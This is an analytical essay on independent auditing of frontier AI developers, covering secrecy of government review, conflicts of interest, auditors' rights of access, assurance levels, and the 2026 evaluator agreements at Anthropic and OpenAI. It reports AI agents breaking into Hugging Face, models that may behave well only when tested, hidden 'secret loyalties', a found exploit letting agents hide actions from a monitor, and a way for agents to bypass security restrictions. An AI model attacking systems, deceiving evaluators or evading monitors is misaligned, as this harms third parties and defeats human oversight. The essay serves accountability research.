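Critics of the American framework mostly accept that governments should test powerful models and keep some of the testing secret, but they object to the government keeping the rules secret too. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a left-right coalition called for the government to publish the framework, and argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the rules. The government had largely left developers of open models out of the preview. That omission is easier to understand if the framework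 exempts open models, but smaller developers of closed models still have to guess what the government expects.

In Semafor's *View*, a columnist replied that the critics were imagining a finished system that did not exist. He argued that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the review's useful purpose is to give the government a head start on what is coming. That could help it with offensive and defensive cyber operations, which any government would want to keep private.

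This is a reasonable defence of secrecy, but it weakens the case for treating the review as an audit. A government that gets early access to prepare its own cyber operations is acting partly as a customer. It may learn a lot about a model without checking the developer's safety claims.

De Mooy has the better answer. For decades, the American government published the export-control thresholds that brought a product under review, such as encryption key length, but kept its methods of assessment classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing the capabilities that trigger a review and keeping the test questions secret. It could also release yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. None of this would help an adversary find out which exploits the government can detect.

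A government could publish its criteria for approving auditing organizations without revealing its intelligence about any one of them. An organization that failed would at least know which standard it had to meet, and outsiders could notice if the government approved only organizations friendly to it.

### A government that uses the models it tests

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, object that the executive branch has a conflict of interest. Every government body able to test frontier models for hidden aims belongs to the executive, which also uses the models and has great power over the companies that make them. Dillingham and colleagues worry most about a "secret loyalty", in which training has taught a model to favour a particular person or institution whenever it can. An official might want a model to leave evidence against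 the administration out of an intelligence summary, and the agencies responsible for catching this would work for the same administration.

The executive branch already uses AI extensively. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Pentagon's AI office describes its aim as an "SI-First" military, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Emil Michael, who oversees that office, also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, so he helps both to buy the technology and to set policy on its risks.

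The government could influence a developer without giving an order. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, as Dillingham and colleagues note, and the executive also controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that companies were pitching safety ideas to keep their federal contracts. Such a company might shape a model to please officials before anyone asked. Either party could be tempted to use this influence. Dillingham and colleagues cite the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. An appeals court ruled that pressure unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

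Clearing private auditors would not necessarily solve this. An organization with government contracts can more easily find a sponsor for a facility clearance, but those contracts also give it a reason to keep officials happy. In July 2026 the Pentagon awarded an $821 million order for work on a military data platform to Accenture Federal Services, which belongs to the same group as Faculty, Anthropic's embedded evaluator. There is no sign that the order has affected Faculty's work, but a rule requiring auditors to be independent only of the developer would not cover this connection.

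Defenders of government testing can fairly reply that a government has good reasons to test the models it uses. A general whose staff rely on a model, for example, wants to know if a foreign power has planted a backdoor in it. Dillingham and colleagues agree that the executive has every incentive to catch models that favour a developer or a foreign state. Their objection applies to models that favour the executive itself, a narrower but grave problem.

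They want Congress to create another government body, a technical team of its own with legal authority to test the models that the government uses. Congress could perhaps do this by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised it on science. Until then, they want independent researchers to test the commercial versions, since many officials use the same ones as the public. But in an experiment they describe, auditors with a model's weights and training data found its hidden goal, while a team that could only send it prompts failed. Independent researchers could start immediately, but to find a secret loyalty they would probably need material that only the developer can give them.

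## The case for a right of access that no gatekeeper can refuse

A developer that can turn away any auditor can turn away the one most likely to find a problem, and a government that uses the same models has some of the same incentives to do so. People who hold the third view think neither should have the final say over access. An auditor who meets a published standard would have a right to the evidence the audit requires. Auditors would still undergo background checks and sign confidentiality agreements. A developer that wanted to exclude one would have to give a reason, and someone else would judge it.

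METR's early work shows how little an auditor can promise the public without a guaranteed right of access. In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude in partnership with their developers. METR later explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that these tests should not be called audits. Its staff worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. They also lacked the access they needed for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that their findings would affect deployment decisions.

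### Account bans, lawsuits and closed models

In 2024 many outside researchers were asking only for permission to test public products without punishment. Terms of service often prohibited attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which are a large part of safety testing. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, had talked to dozens of researchers about this, according to Duo's *The Emerging Ecosystem Dedicated to AI Accountability*. He found that some elite teams with connections at companies such as OpenAI or Google were more comfortable doing the work, while others chose less sensitive topics or hesitated to publish.

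In March 2024, Longpre and about 350 others signed an open letter asking AI companies for two voluntary commitments. A "legal safe harbor" would protect researchers from lawsuits if they tested in good faith and followed established rules for disclosing flaws. A "technical safe harbor" would stop companies from closing researchers' accounts for such testing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* announced the letter alongside a paper by 23 authors.

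The signatories also wanted companies to give up some of their power to choose testers. They proposed that independent reviewers handle researchers' applications, which would ease "the concern of companies selecting their own evaluators" (quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations*, 2024).

Mearian reported in Computerworld that OpenAI had slightly widened its own safe harbor to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. According to the researchers, other companies had suspended accounts or changed their terms to deter some kinds of testing. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) was still calling on companies to promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules, because broad bans on "reverse engineering" could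 discourage people from looking for flaws.

A safe harbor protects people who test the finished product, but it doesn't give them access to anything else. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can reach a model's weights and internal states can attack it more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor who knows how a company built a model can aim tests at the model's likely weaknesses.

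In May 2026, Apollo Research (2026) made this argument more urgently, warning that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, in which people can no longer monitor, correct or stop an AI system. A model that can recognise a test can behave well until the test is over, and an auditor who sees only its answers may not notice.

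Apollo Research audits AI systems and would benefit from better access, so it isn't a neutral source. But Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment that also supports the case for better access. Only the auditors who had the model's weights and training data found its hidden goal.

### What an audit has to rule out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what auditors would need. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, though the paper notes that not every author endorses every claim.

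Supporters of a guaranteed right of access want auditors to examine the whole company, because findings that are correct for one model can be wrong for the developer as a whole. For example, a company's public chatbot might be well protected while its engineers use a less restricted version with access to internal systems. An auditor who saw only the chatbot would write an accurate report that misled readers about the company. The report can also become misleading within days if the company connects the chatbot to a new tool or relaxes a filter.

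Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion, whereas the access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues (AL1 to AL3) describe what an auditor can see and do. Each AAL adds to the access given at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access and powers | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
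| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Undisclosed training runs; gaps between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and of safety decisions; interviews across departments | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
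| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Several independently selected teams; tamper-evident records; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

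Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They considered AAL-1 achievable in January 2026 and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of that year, if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

An auditor can't reach the upper two levels if the developer picks the evidence. Suppose a company's chips could have done 100 units of work last quarter, and the records it hands over account for 80. The remaining 20 might be idle time or an undisclosed training run. An auditor limited to a fixed list of documents can report the gap but can't explain it or rule out a hidden run. With authority to examine any system, the auditor could ask for the missing logs and question the engineers who ran the machines.

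The argument doesn't strictly require a law, because a company could volunteer for an AAL-3 audit. But the company would have to give up its power to refuse access for several years, even if the auditor finds something embarrassing. A promise it could withdraw after the first bad report would not provide that level of assurance.

This is a good argument about what high assurance requires, but it doesn't establish that every frontier developer needs high assurance now. Brundage and colleagues would start every frontier developer at AAL-1 and have the leading companies move up to AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The paper recommends eight next steps, including accrediting auditors and requiring audits in government purchasing, but none is a general legal duty to admit auditors.

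AAL-4 also brings back the kind of gatekeeper that a right of access is supposed to restrain. Brundage and colleagues think audits at this level would probably need government involvement and might require security clearances. An auditor with an unlimited right to a developer's records could therefore still depend on a security agency for access to other evidence.

### Investigations that follow the evidence

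On 28 July 2026, the week after OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth.

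The investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as a round of training that rewarded similar behaviour, and check whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

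Investigating an incident takes much more than a company's summary. Investigators would need to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests ablation tests, which involve removing part of the training data to see how it affected the model. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site.

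The case for a right of access is strongest after an incident like this. Hugging Face could count the agents' roughly 17,600 actions, but it needed OpenAI's evidence to learn why they had attacked. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A company that was slow to recognise an incident may also be a poor judge of which records explain it. A right of access is also easier to define when the investigation is limited to one event.

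In October METR proposed alignment assessments, which don't require an incident to begin. Mother Jones describes their aim as understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. OpenAI called the proposal "a broad survey of misalignment" in a footnote quoted by thezvi, and acknowledged that its own November agreement with METR was narrower.

A right of access is harder to define for alignment assessments than for investigations of break-ins. Someone investigating a break-in can ask for the records of that break-in, whereas an alignment assessor is looking for behaviour that nobody has reported. The assessor can't know in advance which files will matter, which is why METR wants access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. A developer could reasonably object that a right to look for anything has no obvious limit. The best reply is to limit the assessment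 by time and subject, for example to three months on whether models conceal their behaviour, and let the assessor choose where to look within those limits.

### The pledges of September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI accepted much of this argument in principle when they promised embedded evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

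These pledges weaken the claim that deep access is too dangerous to give anyone outside the company. But they left both companies free to choose the evaluators and define "employee-level". Anthropic acknowledged that there were no settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding, according to Tom's Guide. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had made his promise. "Why are we having these conversations at all?" he asked his colleagues, in a statement reproduced by thezvi. An auditor with a right of access would still have to arrange practical details such as passwords and desks, but would not have to negotiate for permission to see the evidence.

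A right of access that no gatekeeper can refuse matters most for checking whether a developer follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's primary job. A developer has many reasons to want help finding flaws in a model, but fewer to want an outsider to find out that a manager skipped a promised test.

### Money, access and frightened staff

A right of access would achieve little if the developer could pressure auditors in other ways, such as through significant other business with them. Evaluators objected to such business in an open letter that appeared by early October. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

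*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers had funded some of the outside evaluations of their own models. It traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Companies had done 68% of these evaluations internally. The study counts only what evaluators and funders disclose.

An auditor that refuses payment still depends on developers for access. METR's *Featured Research* says that the group accepts no compensation for assessing risks, although companies give it access and tokens. A developer can still decline to invite METR back. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face break-in, a reader praised the researchers' work but wrote that their access to future incidents depended entirely on OpenAI's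 goodwill.

Employees are vulnerable too. CNBC reported that after OpenAI dismissed Balesni, he wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about their phones being searched for messages to outsiders. OpenAI said he had broken its rules on sensitive information, and it disputes that he was dismissed for talking to evaluators. Whoever is right, auditors will learn little from interviews if staff think they could be fired for answering honestly. A workable right of access would have to protect employees who answer an auditor's questions. It could still let the company discipline someone who sent the same information to a competitor.

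### Who counts as qualified

If only qualified auditors have a right of access, whoever defines "qualified" becomes a gatekeeper. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The government would have final approval of the non-profit's standards, and an auditor could lose its accreditation.

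This would move the power to refuse rather than abolish it. It would still be an improvement, because the overseer would apply the same standards to every auditor and wouldn't be deciding on access to its own offices. But a government that disliked an auditor's findings could press the overseer to withdraw the auditor's accreditation, so the overseer would need to publish its reasons and offer a quick appeal.

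Accreditation also doesn't settle how many auditors can enter. If 30 organisations qualified and all had a right of access, a developer could spend more time hosting audits than fixing what they found. Brundage and colleagues envisage a lead auditor who brings in specialists as subcontractors. The right would then belong to the lead auditor, and someone other than the developer would have to make the appointment, because a developer choosing among the 30 could pick the most lenient.

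### Hostile auditors

A hostile auditor might be one who wants to steal secrets or one who has already decided that the company is dangerous, and these two problems need different answers.

The risk of theft is serious. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, though they don't attribute the thefts to auditors. They propose that auditors use monitored company devices or work on the developer's premises, and that only some members of a team see the most sensitive material. Auditors who mishandled it could face lawsuits and lose their professional standing. These measures wouldn't stop a determined spy from memorising a training method. A right of access that prevented a developer from objecting even to a suspected spy would be reckless, and no safety benefit requires it. The developer should be able to object to a named person on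 evidence, as long as it can't also cancel the audit.

An auditor biased against a company is less dangerous than developers might fear. Someone who has criticised the company for years may still read a log correctly. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, and making audit procedures transparent and reproducible where feasible so that another team could check a hostile conclusion. Developers can also reply in public. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect an auditor who is too friendly, because the evidence that would expose the auditor's mistake stays inside the company.

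### Whether auditors could make use of the access

An auditor with access to every file might still reach the wrong conclusion. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings other than the ones tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies evaluations, said they become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

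The difficulty of predicting a model's future behaviour is a good reason to doubt any certificate declaring a model safe, but a weaker reason to keep auditors out. Many of the questions METR wants to ask are about past events, such as whether a safeguard was on, and auditors can answer them from logs and interviews without predicting what the model will do.

The amount of material is a bigger obstacle. METR and Redwood had so much to read at OpenAI that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A right to see everything would need to come with enough time and computing power to examine it, or auditors could miss something important even when a developer complied in full.

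### What small developers would pay

An audit that would be a minor expense for OpenAI could be a serious one for a small company. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, even an AAL-1 audit would cost 3% to 6% of a $10 million annual budget, not counting the time engineers spend answering questions. If every developer had to pay this, some would sell to a larger company or stop training their own models, and the market would become more concentrated.

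Most small developers would never have to undergo an audit under this proposal, because it covers only general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. As an illustration, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the more demanding AAL-2 could apply to companies that in the previous year had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. A start-up adapting someone else's older model for dentists would fall outside both groups.

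The hard case is a small company that trains a model close to the frontier. Exempting it would leave a gap, because the company's size doesn't make the model less dangerous. Charging every developer a levy in proportion to its revenue would be fairer than charging the small company the full cost of its audit. Auditors would also no longer depend on fees from the companies they audit, a condition Brundage and colleagues would set from AAL-3 upwards.

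## What access developers gave auditors in 2025 and 2026

Whether auditors need a guaranteed right of access depends partly on whether developers' terms have changed what auditors could find. Good evidence of this would be an admission by an auditor or a developer, or a case in which deeper access gave a different answer to the same question. Much of the criticism of the terms is weaker evidence because it predicts what auditors will miss in assessments that had barely begun by December 2026. The engagements of 2025 and 2026 show that developers limited what auditors could tell the public, but there is much less evidence that the terms led any auditor to a wrong conclusion.

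### Tests before release

Before embedded evaluation, outside auditors mostly tested models around the time of launch. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, surveyed developers about these tests. In response, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved during training) and the final candidates for launch. It reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

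An auditor can compare early checkpoints with the finished model to see whether a behaviour appeared late in training. But OpenAI decided which outside findings were relevant enough to include in its own documents.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with somewhat richer material (METR 2026). OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning, all through its API. It also supplied a setup guide for its Codex software and its updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Most of this falls under AL1, the lowest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

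METR had less freedom over what it published. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. Lawyers can check a draft for secrets, so secrecy is a poor reason to also give a say to the communications team, which looks after the company's reputation. METR disclosed the arrangement at the top of the post, so readers could take it into account, but any effect on the findings is only suspected.

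The questionnaire came from METR's exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The exercise's terms were better in one respect, because METR could mark where a company's redactions had removed something important to METR's conclusions. But a questionnaire is a limited source, because an auditor with only a company's written answers can't tell an honest mistake from a self-serving one.

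Auditors sometimes decline to give a formal assessment. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the group's assessments by model, and its entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, dated 5 February 2026, has one key finding: "We declined to provide any formal assessment". Apollo had been examining the alignment risks of one checkpoint. On the same date, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had near-perfect scores, above the human baselines, on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research.

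Apollo's one-line entry doesn't explain the refusal. If Anthropic gave Apollo too few days, Anthropic's terms were at fault. But if the model behaved differently because it recognised the tests, Apollo faced a scientific problem that more time might not have solved. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about access. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment, which deprived the public of an independent opinion and had no obvious consequences for Anthropic.

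### Two investigations at OpenAI

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in in the summer of 2026. They had expected to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

If OpenAI had limited the outsiders to two days, they would have written their report from an incomplete record. Nobody has shown that OpenAI withheld the missing transcripts deliberately, and a company sorting through the traces of a large swarm of agents could easily overlook some. But the outsiders had to notice the gaps themselves, and they could return only because OpenAI agreed to it.

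OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

Their admission that fear of discouraging future invitations shaped how they drafted and redacted the report is direct evidence that dependence on developers' goodwill affected a published report. The admission concerns how they presented the findings, not what they concluded. Their worry was reasonable, because a harsher report might have served readers better this time but left the public with no outside investigation after the next incident.

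METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed there.

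They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. An auditor without this deep access, working only from prompts, would have struggled to find either problem.

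OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. The summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the two groups could not independently disclose any redactions.

Companies have good reasons to keep the details of an exploit private, at least until they have fixed it. Those reasons don't justify hiding that something was redacted, because disclosing this tells an attacker almost nothing. Without that disclosure, a reader can't know whether OpenAI removed a file name or a serious flaw. METR and Redwood had accepted these terms, but said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

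### Editorial control and the October dismissals

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence for auditors in September. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic partly denied the description, saying it did not accurately characterise "all" of its discussions, but confirmed that it wanted to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports and was only following its standard practice of redacting confidential information.

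The difference between approving a report and redacting it depends on how much of it counts as confidential. AI companies already use contracts that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and Reuters has seen one. OpenAI's sample contracts from 2025 treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the tester's own work as confidential. With a definition that broad, a company could redact most of a report without claiming the right to approve it.

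OpenAI also told Reuters that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions, but METR and Redwood did not have that right in the monitoring pilot. The pilot may have been an exception, since The Straits Times notes that some earlier evaluations had allowed such disclosure. Even so, the companies' general descriptions of their practice evidently do not reliably show what a particular contract allows. Evaluators had already published their minimum conditions in an open letter in September: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

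The demand for protection became more pressing in October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees. According to thezvi, they were safety researchers closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face report. Two of them blamed their dismissal on their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that one, Mikita Balesni, broke its rules on sensitive information.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who gives an auditor a document without permission is communicating with an evaluator and may also be breaking a confidentiality rule. The disagreement would then be about whether the rule was reasonable, given that the company had invited the auditor in. The public statements don't settle the matter, which would require knowing exactly what the three had shared and what OpenAI had authorised.

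The dismissals can't have affected the Hugging Face report, which had already come out in August. They may affect later audits if employees withhold information they might otherwise have volunteered. This is a reasonable suspicion, since Balesni has said that former colleagues were frightened. An auditor would have trouble demonstrating it, because the notes wouldn't show that anything had been withheld.

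### Anthropic's terms for METR, SecureBio and Faculty

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Reuters describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing for auditors. In the first, auditors carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may still require redactions. The third adds employee-like access. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, newer partners start in lower tiers while Anthropic finds out whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources.

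METR was the only organization in the third tier in October. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The team keeps its work from the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds the model architecture by default because METR's people may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal check, when there is a strong enough reason.

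The agreement also bars Anthropic from vetoing publication of METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories the two sides agreed on in advance. METR may say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to financial regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic is acting voluntarily and the published terms don't give METR a right to stay.

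SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of an earlier report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio could benefit if Anthropic thinks well of its work. That doesn't mean SecureBio will soften the review, but it does let a developer decide whether its own assessor gets more access.

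Faculty was the first auditor Anthropic named, in September, but the two had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Its planned work includes simulated attacks and tests of models' alignment and safeguards. In October Anthropic said that all its partners except METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR.

METR says it takes no payment from Anthropic, whereas Faculty's parent company, Accenture, does, even though Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Clubic reports that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such audits. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of Anthropic's ties with the AI safety movement from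 which METR emerged.

### OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors a month later, on 16 November. ITPro quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible. The four agreements differ considerably. The table compares them with Anthropic's, using the terms thezvi quotes and the account of Apollo's agreement in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

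| Auditor | Team and scope | What it may examine | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space and company hardware | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No approval needed; redactions in narrow categories, which METR may challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Material for a narrow review | Anthropic must approve |
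| Faculty at Anthropic | Simulated attacks, alignment tests, tests of safeguards | Less than METR | Narrower rights than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, assessing four claims | Relevant code and data, training records, checkpoints, monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run; a second assessment not yet settled | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general practice is to redact confidential information |
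| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a follow-on of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, safety documents | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Training runs and model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

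Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI wants it to check four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that someone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. Apollo can see the rewards and reasoning from training runs, which chat access would not show.

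METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. However, the agreement specified the run, and METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents.

Goodfire is the hardest of the four to call an auditor because its main audience is OpenAI, the company it is assessing. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. The blog also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may help OpenAI make its models safer, but the other three will probably be more useful to outsiders who want a check on OpenAI's claims.

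### Who may talk to whom

OpenAI's terms differ most sharply from Anthropic's agreement in restricting whom assessors may talk to. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR. Mother Jones reports that Transluce may likewise speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

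Apollo also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If the logs confirm it, Apollo can report it. If Apollo can't find the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to attest that the engineer was right. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't reveal that the monitoring system was off.

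There is a defensible reason for such a rule, since people misremember and an auditor shouldn't publish office gossip as fact. But a second witness would address that concern just as well as a corporate attestation. An engineer who isn't on the approved list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo without OpenAI hearing about it, and after the October dismissals, some employees will probably avoid such conversations.

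OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the list, and that they can use a process to obtain the company's statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, described the access as "deep" and said it covered the tools and models most important for checking safety claims.

Mother Jones' report that OpenAI also approves the assessors' own team members "in many cases" needs caution. The magazine doesn't identify the agreements that contain this condition, and the terms that thezvi quotes from the announcements don't mention it. The approved list that NPR describes covers OpenAI's employees, not assessors. Mother Jones' parent organisation is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine discloses. As of December 2026, it was unconfirmed whether OpenAI could reject a qualified person without a reason, though a company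 that hands out passes and laptops will check who gets them.

### How the contracts compare with the pledges

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to the September pledges. Its exceptions include model architecture, which could matter to an audit, but an ordinary employee may not see everything either. OpenAI's agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised, because auditors have to work from a list of approved colleagues and few employees do. OpenAI described the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord but, as thezvi noticed, didn't mention Altman's pledge.

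OpenAI can fairly call this a first phase. Apollo called its own pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, and thezvi, a critic of the terms, still considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable. Apollo also secured an important protection against OpenAI withholding or redacting material because it is unfavourable. OpenAI may still do either if providing the material is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property.

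That promise will be difficult to enforce because a document about training may be both embarrassing and valuable intellectual property. If OpenAI withheld such a document, only someone who had read it could say which was the reason.

The clearest omission is whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None of the four assessments examines this, so the terms certainly restrict what auditors can find. It is not known whether the terms will also distort the answers to the questions that OpenAI did allow. If Apollo had started on the day of the announcement, its four months would run until the middle of March 2027.

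### What METR found at Anthropic and what it could publish

The best test of how access affects findings comes from a separate METR project at Anthropic that studied how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI.

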